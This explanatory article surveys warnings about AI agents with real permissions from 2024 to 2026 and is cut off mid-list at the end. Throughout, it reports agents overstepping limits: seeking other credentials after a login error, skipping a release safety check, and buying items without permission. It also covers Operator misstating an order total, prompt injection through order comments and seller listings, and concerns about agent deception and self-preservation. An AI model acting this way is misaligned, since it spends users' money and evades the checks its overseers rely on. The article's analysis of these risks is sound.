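# Warnings about giving unreliable AI agents real permissions, 2024 to 2026

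## AI agents and the permissions they were given from late 2024

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for a person to read, an agent can book a table, edit a file or delete records. In October 2024, AI companies began to offer agents that operate ordinary computers, and critics have warned ever since that such agents are too unreliable for the access people give them. Much of the argument concerns permissions, meaning what a system technically lets an agent do (read, write, delete, send, pay), as opposed to what somebody has told it to do. Public mishaps, from deleted databases to unwanted purchases, have kept the argument going while agents have become far more capable.

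### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. A coding agent writes and changes software and can run commands on a machine. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, a list of available tools and some facts about the computer into one long text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message.

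The model generates its closing message (Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for") the same way it generates the rest of its output, and no step in the basic loop checks that message against the files. Every model also has a limit on how much text it can take in. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model may then receive an early instruction only in condensed form.

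A computer-use agent runs the same loop through a screen. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that works with the buttons, menus and text fields people see, so it needs no special connection to each website. The model clicks, scrolls or types, then receives a new screenshot showing the result.

### One small task

Suppose a developer at a small online shop tells an agent to "clean up the test records". The shop keeps its customers and orders in a production system, the live one that real users depend on. It also has a test copy, but over the years some dummy customers have ended up in the live database too. The agent's first call lists the databases, and its second finds every record with "test" in the name.

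With read permission alone, the agent can produce a list, which may be wrong, but it can't change the records. If it can also send data out, it may leak customers' details. With write permission, it can mark records as inactive, and a real customer named Testa can't log in if the agent mistakes her account for a test account. With delete permission, it can remove her account and order history. If it can also use the shop's payment account, it may refund the "test" orders with the company's money.

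The example is invented, but similar incidents have happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes several in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, drawn from its internal log of incidents with its own coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The log also includes attempts to change the structure of a production database.

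For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000 calls, to be irreversible. The figure is rough because a Claude model did the classifying and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

### Instructions and limits

If a developer adds "do not touch the live data" to the prompt, the model becomes less likely, perhaps much less likely, to produce a call that changes the live database, but if it produces one anyway, the call will work. With a technical limit, such as a database account that can read the live data but not change it, the same call returns an error whatever the prompt contains.

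Codex uses both written instructions and a sandbox to limit what its agent does. The harness adds a message to the prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user. It also runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) inside the sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent whose shell commands are sandboxed can therefore still reach a live database through another tool.

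Engineers have a few older methods for this sort of problem, each with a weakness. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. In the shop, that means an account that can delete from the test copy and nothing else. This rule is awkward to apply to agents because people give them open-ended tasks and often don't know beforehand which permissions those tasks will need. Anthropic describes sandboxes, another of these methods, as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

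An approval step makes the agent wait for a person to allow an action, so its protection depends on how carefully that person reads the request. Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It will restore Ms Testa's account if the shop has a recent backup that the agent could not also delete, but it will not recall an email that has already been sent.

An agent's reach (what its tools let it do) and its autonomy (how far it acts without its user) are separate choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator, which has little reach but a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more reach and less autonomy. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision and defines five levels by the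 user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. A capable agent can operate at any level. From late 2024, though, the companies extended reach and autonomy together.

### The first products, and what their makers promised

Anthropic went first on 22 October 2024, when it released "computer use", which let outside developers direct Claude to look at a screen, move the cursor and type. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Claude's results on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, were consistent with that caution. It scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, against 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. It also had trouble scrolling and dragging.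 Several companies were nevertheless already trying it on jobs that took dozens or even hundreds of steps.

Forecasts in January 2025 were much bolder. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* that 2025 might see the first agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". At Davos that month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a "virtual collaborator" that would write and test code, message colleagues and check in with its user periodically. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* reports that he expected a very strong version that year, with the caveat "I do suspect, I'm not promising". He was less guarded with the Financial Times, saying that 2025 would be the year AI could do the work of a PhD student or an early-career professional. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly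 been a dud*, Gary Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, later compared that remark with the results. On 1 January 2025 Marcus had predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, at first only to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. When he presented it, Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". In *Introducing Operator*, the programmer Willison (2025) recorded this definition and called "agent" a "notoriously vague term". Operator used its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it would hand control to the user for passwords and card details, ask before submitting an order or sending an email, and decline banking transactions. It also required the user to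 watch it on email and financial sites, and OpenAI added that "no system is flawless".

Coding agents that worked on developers' own machines arrived during the same months. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, originally required approval for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It also had a switch, named "dangerously-skip-permissions", that turned off all approval requests. Anthropic warned against using it outside isolated environments.

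ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, combined several tools and forms of access in one product. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running code, connections to services such as Gmail and GitHub, and access to any website where the user logged it in. The agent ran on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted, which the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue at MIT, records as its form of sandboxing. This kept the agent off the user's own machine but did not separate it from accounts the user had opened to it. OpenAI acknowledged that the "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's.

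Altman was blunter on launch day, calling the product "cutting edge and experimental" and "not something I'd yet use for high-stakes uses", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* (2025). In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he also recommends giving agents "the minimum access required to complete a task", which is the principle of least privilege. These warnings don't strictly contradict the January forecast, since agents could change a company's output through low-stakes work alone, but an agent limited to such work is still far from joining the workforce.

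OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent to ask before taking consequential actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for a late version of Operator. These rates are good, but an approval step that depends on the model's decision to ask can't guarantee that the user will be asked. Claude Code's original approval step was firmer in this respect because it applied to every command.

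### Mistakes, tricks and overstepping

Later debates about agents mix complaints that they make mistakes, that outsiders can trick them, and that they knowingly overstep. The shop's test records can go wrong in each of these ways.

In the simplest case, the agent makes a mistake, such as confusing the live database with the test copy, or searching for "test" and also matching the name of a Ms Testa. Anthropic describes such errors as misjudging the "blast radius", the range of things an action affects.

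Suppose a stranger types a line into the shop's order comments, telling any AI system to email the customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the comments while looking for test orders and treats the line as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because the developer's request and the stranger's comment both reach the model as text in the same prompt. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists prompt injection separately from mistakes and reports separate tests for it. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant planted instructions in its visual browser 95% of the time. When the attack required it to fetch private data, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the late version of Operator. The tests covered the model alone, without the monitors OpenAI had built around it.

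An agent oversteps when it knowingly goes around a rule or a refusal. "Knowingly" is used loosely here to mean that the rule or refusal was already in the prompt when the model produced the call that went around it, and it need not imply anything about an inner life. For example, when a database rejects a deletion, the agent searches the configuration files, finds an administrator's password and uses it to delete the records. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, an agent got a login error and began looking for other credentials. In another entry, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check. Anthropic calls this "overeager" because the agent pursues the user's goal past what the user would approve. It reserves "misaligned" for a model with a goal of its own, and wrote in the same 2026 article that it did not then see this in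 practice.

Progress on one of these problems may do little for the others. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but is not necessarily harder to trick, since an attacker can keep rewording malicious instructions until some version works. A more capable agent is, if anything, better at finding passwords it was not meant to use. Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires, helps with all three problems, provided the agent cannot find a password that gives it more access.

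### Longer runs, fewer approvals

Users have given agents more autonomy over time. In early 2026, Claude Code still worked for a median of only about 45 seconds before stopping, but Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile had risen from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That seems plausible for long programming tasks, but it is less reassuring for deletions, which may finish before anyone can interrupt.

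By the second half of 2026 Anthropic was promoting its models as practical to leave running for hours, and said the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with it. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete. Anthropic's February study cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such estimates overstate what agents can do, because at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than OpenAI's measure of its own internal work and 41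 times longer than Google's.

The approval step has largely passed from people to software. On 14 August 2026, Claude Code began starting new sessions on most individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks any it classes as risky. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%.

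The study comes from the company that sells the product. The testers also worked in a mock-up where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own systems may well do better. Even so, the setting alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Anthropic does not claim that the check removes the risk, and it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

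## Early 2025: the case against fully autonomous agents

In February 2025, within weeks of Operator's release, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users cede control to an agent, and that users of a fully autonomous agent cede all of it. The researchers made the same case to general readers in an essay for MIT Technology Review.

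### Five levels of control

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", a paper from Hugging Face, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas much writing on the subject uses "agent" as a yes-or-no label. The paper sorts systems into five levels by how much of a program's flow the model controls. It adapts these levels from a blog post introducing Hugging Face's own library for building agents.

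| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
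| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing new code and running it | Nothing |

In the shop with the test records, a router might read a customer's message and pass it to either refunds or complaints. A multi-step agent could search and mark records until it judged the job finished, using only functions the developer had supplied. A fully autonomous agent would write its own script, which could contain any command the machine accepts.

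The authors object only to this last level, but they define it in two ways. In their table, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, while in their text it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". Codex CLI, which OpenAI launched two months later, was fully autonomous by the first definition but not by the second, so long as its sandbox worked. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (May 2025), Mitchell described full autonomy as itself a spectrum, with the highest risk at the far end, where an agent writes and runs code with no secure environment around it.

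### Fourteen values and a false alarm

The authors collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. From these they drew fourteen values that agents might serve or damage, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each one. Some risks come from the underlying language model and are present at every level of autonomy. The authors judge that risk grows with autonomy for at least eight of the values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For others, such as efficiency and relevance, they think more autonomy could help or hurt.

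Safety worries them most. Actions that look harmless one at a time may do harm in combination. In the interview, Mitchell gives the example of an agent that can read a user's email and post on social media. It might publish something a friend wrote in confidence, with invented details added. An agent that works through the screen has the same control as its user, so it can delete files or spend money on a stored card without setting off any warning.

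The authors see security risks change at the fifth level, where an agent writes its own code and can create a vulnerability that no developer foresaw. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. In discussing truthfulness, the authors add that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. Better accuracy could therefore reduce the number of errors but make each one harder to catch.

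The paper closes with a nuclear false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing one warning system with another. The example supports keeping a person who can veto an irreversible act. It applies less well to the everyday approval of an agent's actions, because the people in 1980 had a second source of information, while someone approving a coding agent's command often has little to go on beyond the agent's own description of it.

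### Does each step up add risk?

The paper's finding that risk rises with autonomy is a judgement, not the result of running agents at each level and counting failures, and it needs some qualification. The paper's scale measures who decides the program's course but leaves out what the program can reach. If one of the two prepared paths in the shop's router deletes the customer's account, a single wrong choice destroys a real record, even though the system is only on the second level. An agent that writes its own code in a sandbox, working on a copy of the database, is at the top level but cannot affect customers.

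The claim is stronger if permissions stay the same from level to level, because each step then gives the model more possible actions and so more possible mistakes. Whether harm rises still depends on how well the model chooses, since a flexible agent may avoid some errors that a rigid program would make every time.

The case against the last step, from the fourth level to the fifth, is stronger, because a developer can no longer list the functions an agent may use and remove the dangerous ones. But this holds only if nothing outside the agent limits what its code can do, and a sandbox or a restricted database account is meant to provide such a limit. The paper's appendix also describes the interaction risks of multi-step agents, which are at the fourth level, as "impossible to predict or prevent". If that is right, it's hard to see why the fourth level should be acceptable and the fifth not.

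The argument depends only partly on agents being unreliable. The risks to accuracy, consistency and truthfulness come largely from language models' errors and should shrink as the models improve. In the interview, Mitchell relied more on the point that developers cannot predict a model's behavior well because they have a poor grasp of what is in its training data. An agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 might still do almost anything on the hundredth. She also sees a conflict between safeguards and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of task. AGI is meant to find solutions nobody has thought of, and safeguards have to anticipate those solutions, which gets harder as agents improve.

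Mitchell once lost three months of her own work by running a delete command one folder too high. She tells the story to show how much damage a short line of code can do. It also shows that skilled people make this mistake, so an agent's error rate should be compared with a person's, not with zero.

### Objections, and autonomy as a design choice

The authors report two kinds of disagreement. Many people don't distinguish between levels of autonomy, which the authors blame for much of the confusion about agents. Others support full autonomy outright. Some researchers think fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence, or offset human error and irrationality. Some want AGI, which on some accounts would have to be fully autonomous, and expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

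The authors answer that people should keep some control even over AGI. Philip Reiner, who interviewed Mitchell, told her he found this inherently contradictory, because the capacity for full autonomy seemed to him the point of AGI. The paper does not really settle this. Its conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" is also hard to reconcile with its appendix, which lists the complete automation of complex processes and possibly environmental breakthroughs among their benefits. The authors may mean that the harms outweigh these benefits, which is a more defensible claim.

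That July, a different group of researchers took a similar position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi et al., 2025). The paper addresses a harder opposing argument, Riesen's 2022 moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues reply that Riesen does not specify whose laws these are or how anyone would check the weapons' reliability. This part of the dispute therefore does depend on reliability, and on who certifies it.

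*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the Knight Institute essay, treats autonomy as a design decision. It rejects the assumption, which it finds in earlier scales including Hugging Face's, that powerful capabilities go with high autonomy. It also defines full autonomy differently: the user can only watch the agent and, in an emergency, switch it off. A coding agent that writes its own scripts but waits for permission to run them would be fully autonomous by the Hugging Face table but well short of full autonomy by this definition.

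The Knight paper does not rule out its top level of autonomy. It predicts that the risks of this level will exceed the benefits in most cases, but says it could be considered where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse, or where a closed environment contains the consequences. The paper also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. If a developer added a tool that could alter a database, the agent would need a new certificate.

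To find an agent's level, a tester would first let it work alone, then add human involvement in stages until it passed a set success rate. This would be informative, but it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not how much harm it does when it fails. The authors also concede that if a user will approve a risky action with one click, an agent that asks first may be about as dangerous as one that doesn't.

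### Other warnings

On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that AI agents would be hyped that year but unreliable outside very narrow uses. The forecast, which concerned only reliability, was one of 25 for the year in *Review of past predictions*, where he listed it under "high confidence". His reason, given in *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, was that reliable agents require a solution to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements, and nobody had a principled one.

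At the end of the year, Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, judged that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He was scoring his own forecast, which had set no threshold for "reliable", but others came to a similar view. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, cites a case in which ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. But Newport treats coding agents as the exception, and programming is a large field to call "very narrow". The forecast, which did not cover 2026, held up well for general-purpose agents in 2025 and less well for coding agents.

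An earlier warning came from *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, an October 2024 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a workshop held there. Participants considered the ability to assess what agents could do and how they affected the world "very limited". On that view, companies were giving agents permissions without good evidence of whether they could be trusted with them.

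Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, feared instead that developers might lose control of powerful AI built as agents. He and the physicist Max Tegmark gave this warning in a podcast recorded at Davos in January 2025 (Newsio, *‘Dangerous proposition’: Top scientists warn of out-of-control AI*, 2025). In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio described the danger as systems that deceive people and act to preserve themselves. As an alternative, he proposed "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and could also monitor agents and act as a guardrail on them.

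More capable agents would resolve much of Marcus's complaint about errors such as picking the wrong record, but they would make Bengio's concern more pressing. Bengio warns that an agent may be very good at its task and still work against the people who deployed it. He returned to this in a 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, noting that researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as models improve at reasoning and planning.

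In *Two models for agentic AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that even an agent that did exactly what its user wanted could cause trouble. He imagines people sending agents to fight their disputes for them, each trained to win. In the game of "chicken", where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, such an agent would never swerve. If both sides had one, this consistency would cause a crash.

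### Second thoughts about the human in the loop

The 2025 paper recommended semi-autonomous agents because people would keep some control over them. By August 2026, two of its authors had doubts about how much that control was worth. OpenAI's models, acting as autonomous agents, had attacked Hugging Face that July (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get the work done while also supervising the agent, whose plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can review them. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over longer periods,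 people who delegate a task also get out of practice and lose the ability to spot the agent's mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as a system does more.

The evidence for this comes partly from older kinds of automation and partly from early studies of AI users, so the size of the long-term effect is uncertain. The short-term effect has firmer support. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught fewer of them after answering many requests, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues would predict.

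They draw nearly the opposite lesson from it, though. Anthropic handed most approvals to software, while the 2026 paper recommends that developers design for the person overseeing the agent, with deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help users catch up on what the agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to notice their own fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. These measures take time, and saving time is a major reason people use agents, so companies may be slow to adopt them without outside pressure.

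## From February 2025: agents that spend their users' money

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler used OpenAI's Operator in early February 2025, about two weeks after its release. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler had to log in to his grocery delivery accounts so Operator could use them, and those accounts also held his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got a notification on his phone that he had just bought something.

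Operator ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking its user first. Delivery, service fees, a tip, a priority charge and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask before submitting an order. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake. OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and was making the confirmation requirements stricter.

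One purchase can't show how often this happened, and Operator did other jobs for Fowler that week without trouble, including a restaurant booking. Its password safeguard worked as intended, since Fowler typed in his own passwords. But logging in also let the agent spend his money, which it didn't need to do to search for prices. If he had used an account with no saved card, the order would have failed even though Operator skipped the confirmation.

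### Wrong items and wrong prices

Choosing the right goods is still hard for many agents. In *ComboShoppingBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 291 shopping tasks in a simulated store built at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. A typical task was to choose compatible parts for a gaming computer within a budget, using the best combination of five or six coupons. The researchers confirmed that each task had a workable basket, and they accepted any basket that met the requirements.

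The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, passed 61.2% of the tasks. With the reasoning switched off, it passed 14.4%. The standard was strict, because a pass also required the best possible use of coupons and a clear, complete account of the prices. With reasoning on, it chose goods that suited the request 83.8% of the time and kept to the budget 86.3% of the time. Some of the budget failures may have been baskets that cost too little, since some tasks gave a price range.

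Agents built on models that anyone can download did worse on a simpler measure. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), they ended with exactly the right cart between 30% and 57% of the time. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026, so both probably overstate the errors of the best current agents.

An agent sometimes gets a price wrong because the seller doesn't list the full price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The rate page leaves out a fee, so even after reading the whole page, the agent can't tell whether the final charge will fit the budget. A better model couldn't read the missing fee either, though it could decline to book.

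### Buying without being told to

Fowler wanted a price, not a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) examined how often agents confuse the two, testing sixteen models on clothing and hotel purchases. The study started from a case where everything favoured buying and changed one thing at a time, such as the return policy, the price or how well the product information answered the shopper's concern. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would allow in each case: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

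When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway in 39% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. The instructions encouraged this by telling the agent that the user did not want interruptions unless necessary, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the job unfinished. The fifteen people were a cautious group who often disagreed with one another, and two of them were authors of the paper. Even when everything favoured buying, they withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to real shops, but the models were clearly more willing to buy than these people were to let them.

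An explicit price limit worked far better than the models' own judgement. When the item cost 20% more than the shopper's limit, the models bought it in 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, the price made little difference unless the instructions urged caution. A written summary of the shopper's preferences also reduced unauthorised purchases, to between 11% and 48%.

Shimizu and colleagues also had a second, cheaper model check whether the product information was good enough before each purchase. This check stopped every purchase based on inadequate information, with about a quarter as many questions to the user as a policy of always asking. The missing information was easy to spot in this test, so the task would be harder in a real shop.

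*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required. Shimizu and colleagues report that permission rules users wrote themselves protected them less well than approving each action did. They also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

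### Agents as shopkeepers and traders

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent as a seller rather than a buyer. A Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

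Claudius lost money. Staff persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it gave away goods including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

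The second phase, described in Anthropic's December 2025 *Project Vend* update, used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds.

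Staff could still trick the agents running the improved shop. During a vote to name the new chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius announced that this colleague had been elected to the job. Another proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought months later, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic had not given Claudius a way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before buying. The shop's improved results therefore came from an agent that could sell goods but needed a person's help to buy them.

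Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), run in December 2025, removed that protection. Claude agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then spent a week trading on their behalf with budgets of $100 each, and nobody approved the individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and most participants were satisfied. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

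In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, and gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Requiring users to confirm deals may not prevent this kind of loss, since a user who sees nothing wrong with a poor deal will approve it.

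### Sellers who exploit the buyer's agent

A real seller has more to gain than the Anthropic staff, who were colleagues playing a game. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's gain was the value of the order minus its price. If any required item or amenity was missing, the value counted as zero, so the customer lost the full price.

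Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or planted instructions into their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older GPT-4o and two small open models often responded to planted instructions by sending every payment to the dishonest business.

All the models also favored the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. This costs the customer little if the offers are alike, but it rewards businesses for replying fast instead of charging less. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total gain for customers fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

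These were 2025 models. In November 2026, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu) tested twelve newer models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, with budgets of a few cents in real digital dollars. Some sellers quoted more than their listed price, demanded payment twice or delivered the wrong thing. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one task and never overpaid or exceeded the budget. The smaller GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers.

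This looks like strong evidence that the best models have become careful buyers, at least where the price list and receipts are available to check. But each model attempted each task only once, and BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service the models used to make their purchases.

### Paying twice

Agents in that benchmark had the most trouble with repeat charges. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it already had, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one published example, Sonnet paid a tenth of a cent again for the same company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing elsewhere for one cent, so it passed the test but spent more. Refusing was still the safer habit, because a seller that collects one repeat payment can ask for another.

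Repeat charges and inflated quotes accounted for 112 of the 141 times a trap succeeded. Even without a better model, ordinary software could catch most of these by comparing each charge with the price list and earlier receipts.

Repetition is a bigger problem with standing instructions such as "keep me stocked". A mistaken subscription may cost too little each month to exceed a limit on single payments. Permissions can also go out of date while an agent works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent has checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The paper proposes a confirmation before the final deal and a cooling-off period after it.

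### How the payment schemes record consent

In autumn 2025, payment and technology companies began to build limits into the payment process. OpenAI, working with the payments company Stripe, introduced buying inside ChatGPT that September. The agent suggested a product, but the user made the purchase by pressing a "Buy" button and confirming the order, shipping and payment details (Fortune, 2025).

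Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a "shared payment token" that lets a seller take a payment without receiving the buyer's card details. The buyer gives a payment method to the agent, which here means the application and the company running it as well as the language model. The agent asks Stripe for a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The agent can cancel the token at any time before the seller uses it to take the payment.

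This protects the buyer from a seller who charges more than agreed. It protects much less against the agent's own mistakes, because the agent sets the maximum to match the order total. For example, an agent that orders $31 eggs by mistake requests a $31 token.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to record what the user wanted as well. More than 60 companies backed it at its launch in September 2025, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In the version described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away goes as follows:

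1. The agent drafts an "open mandate", a set of conditions on what it may buy and how it may pay, which could include a maximum price.
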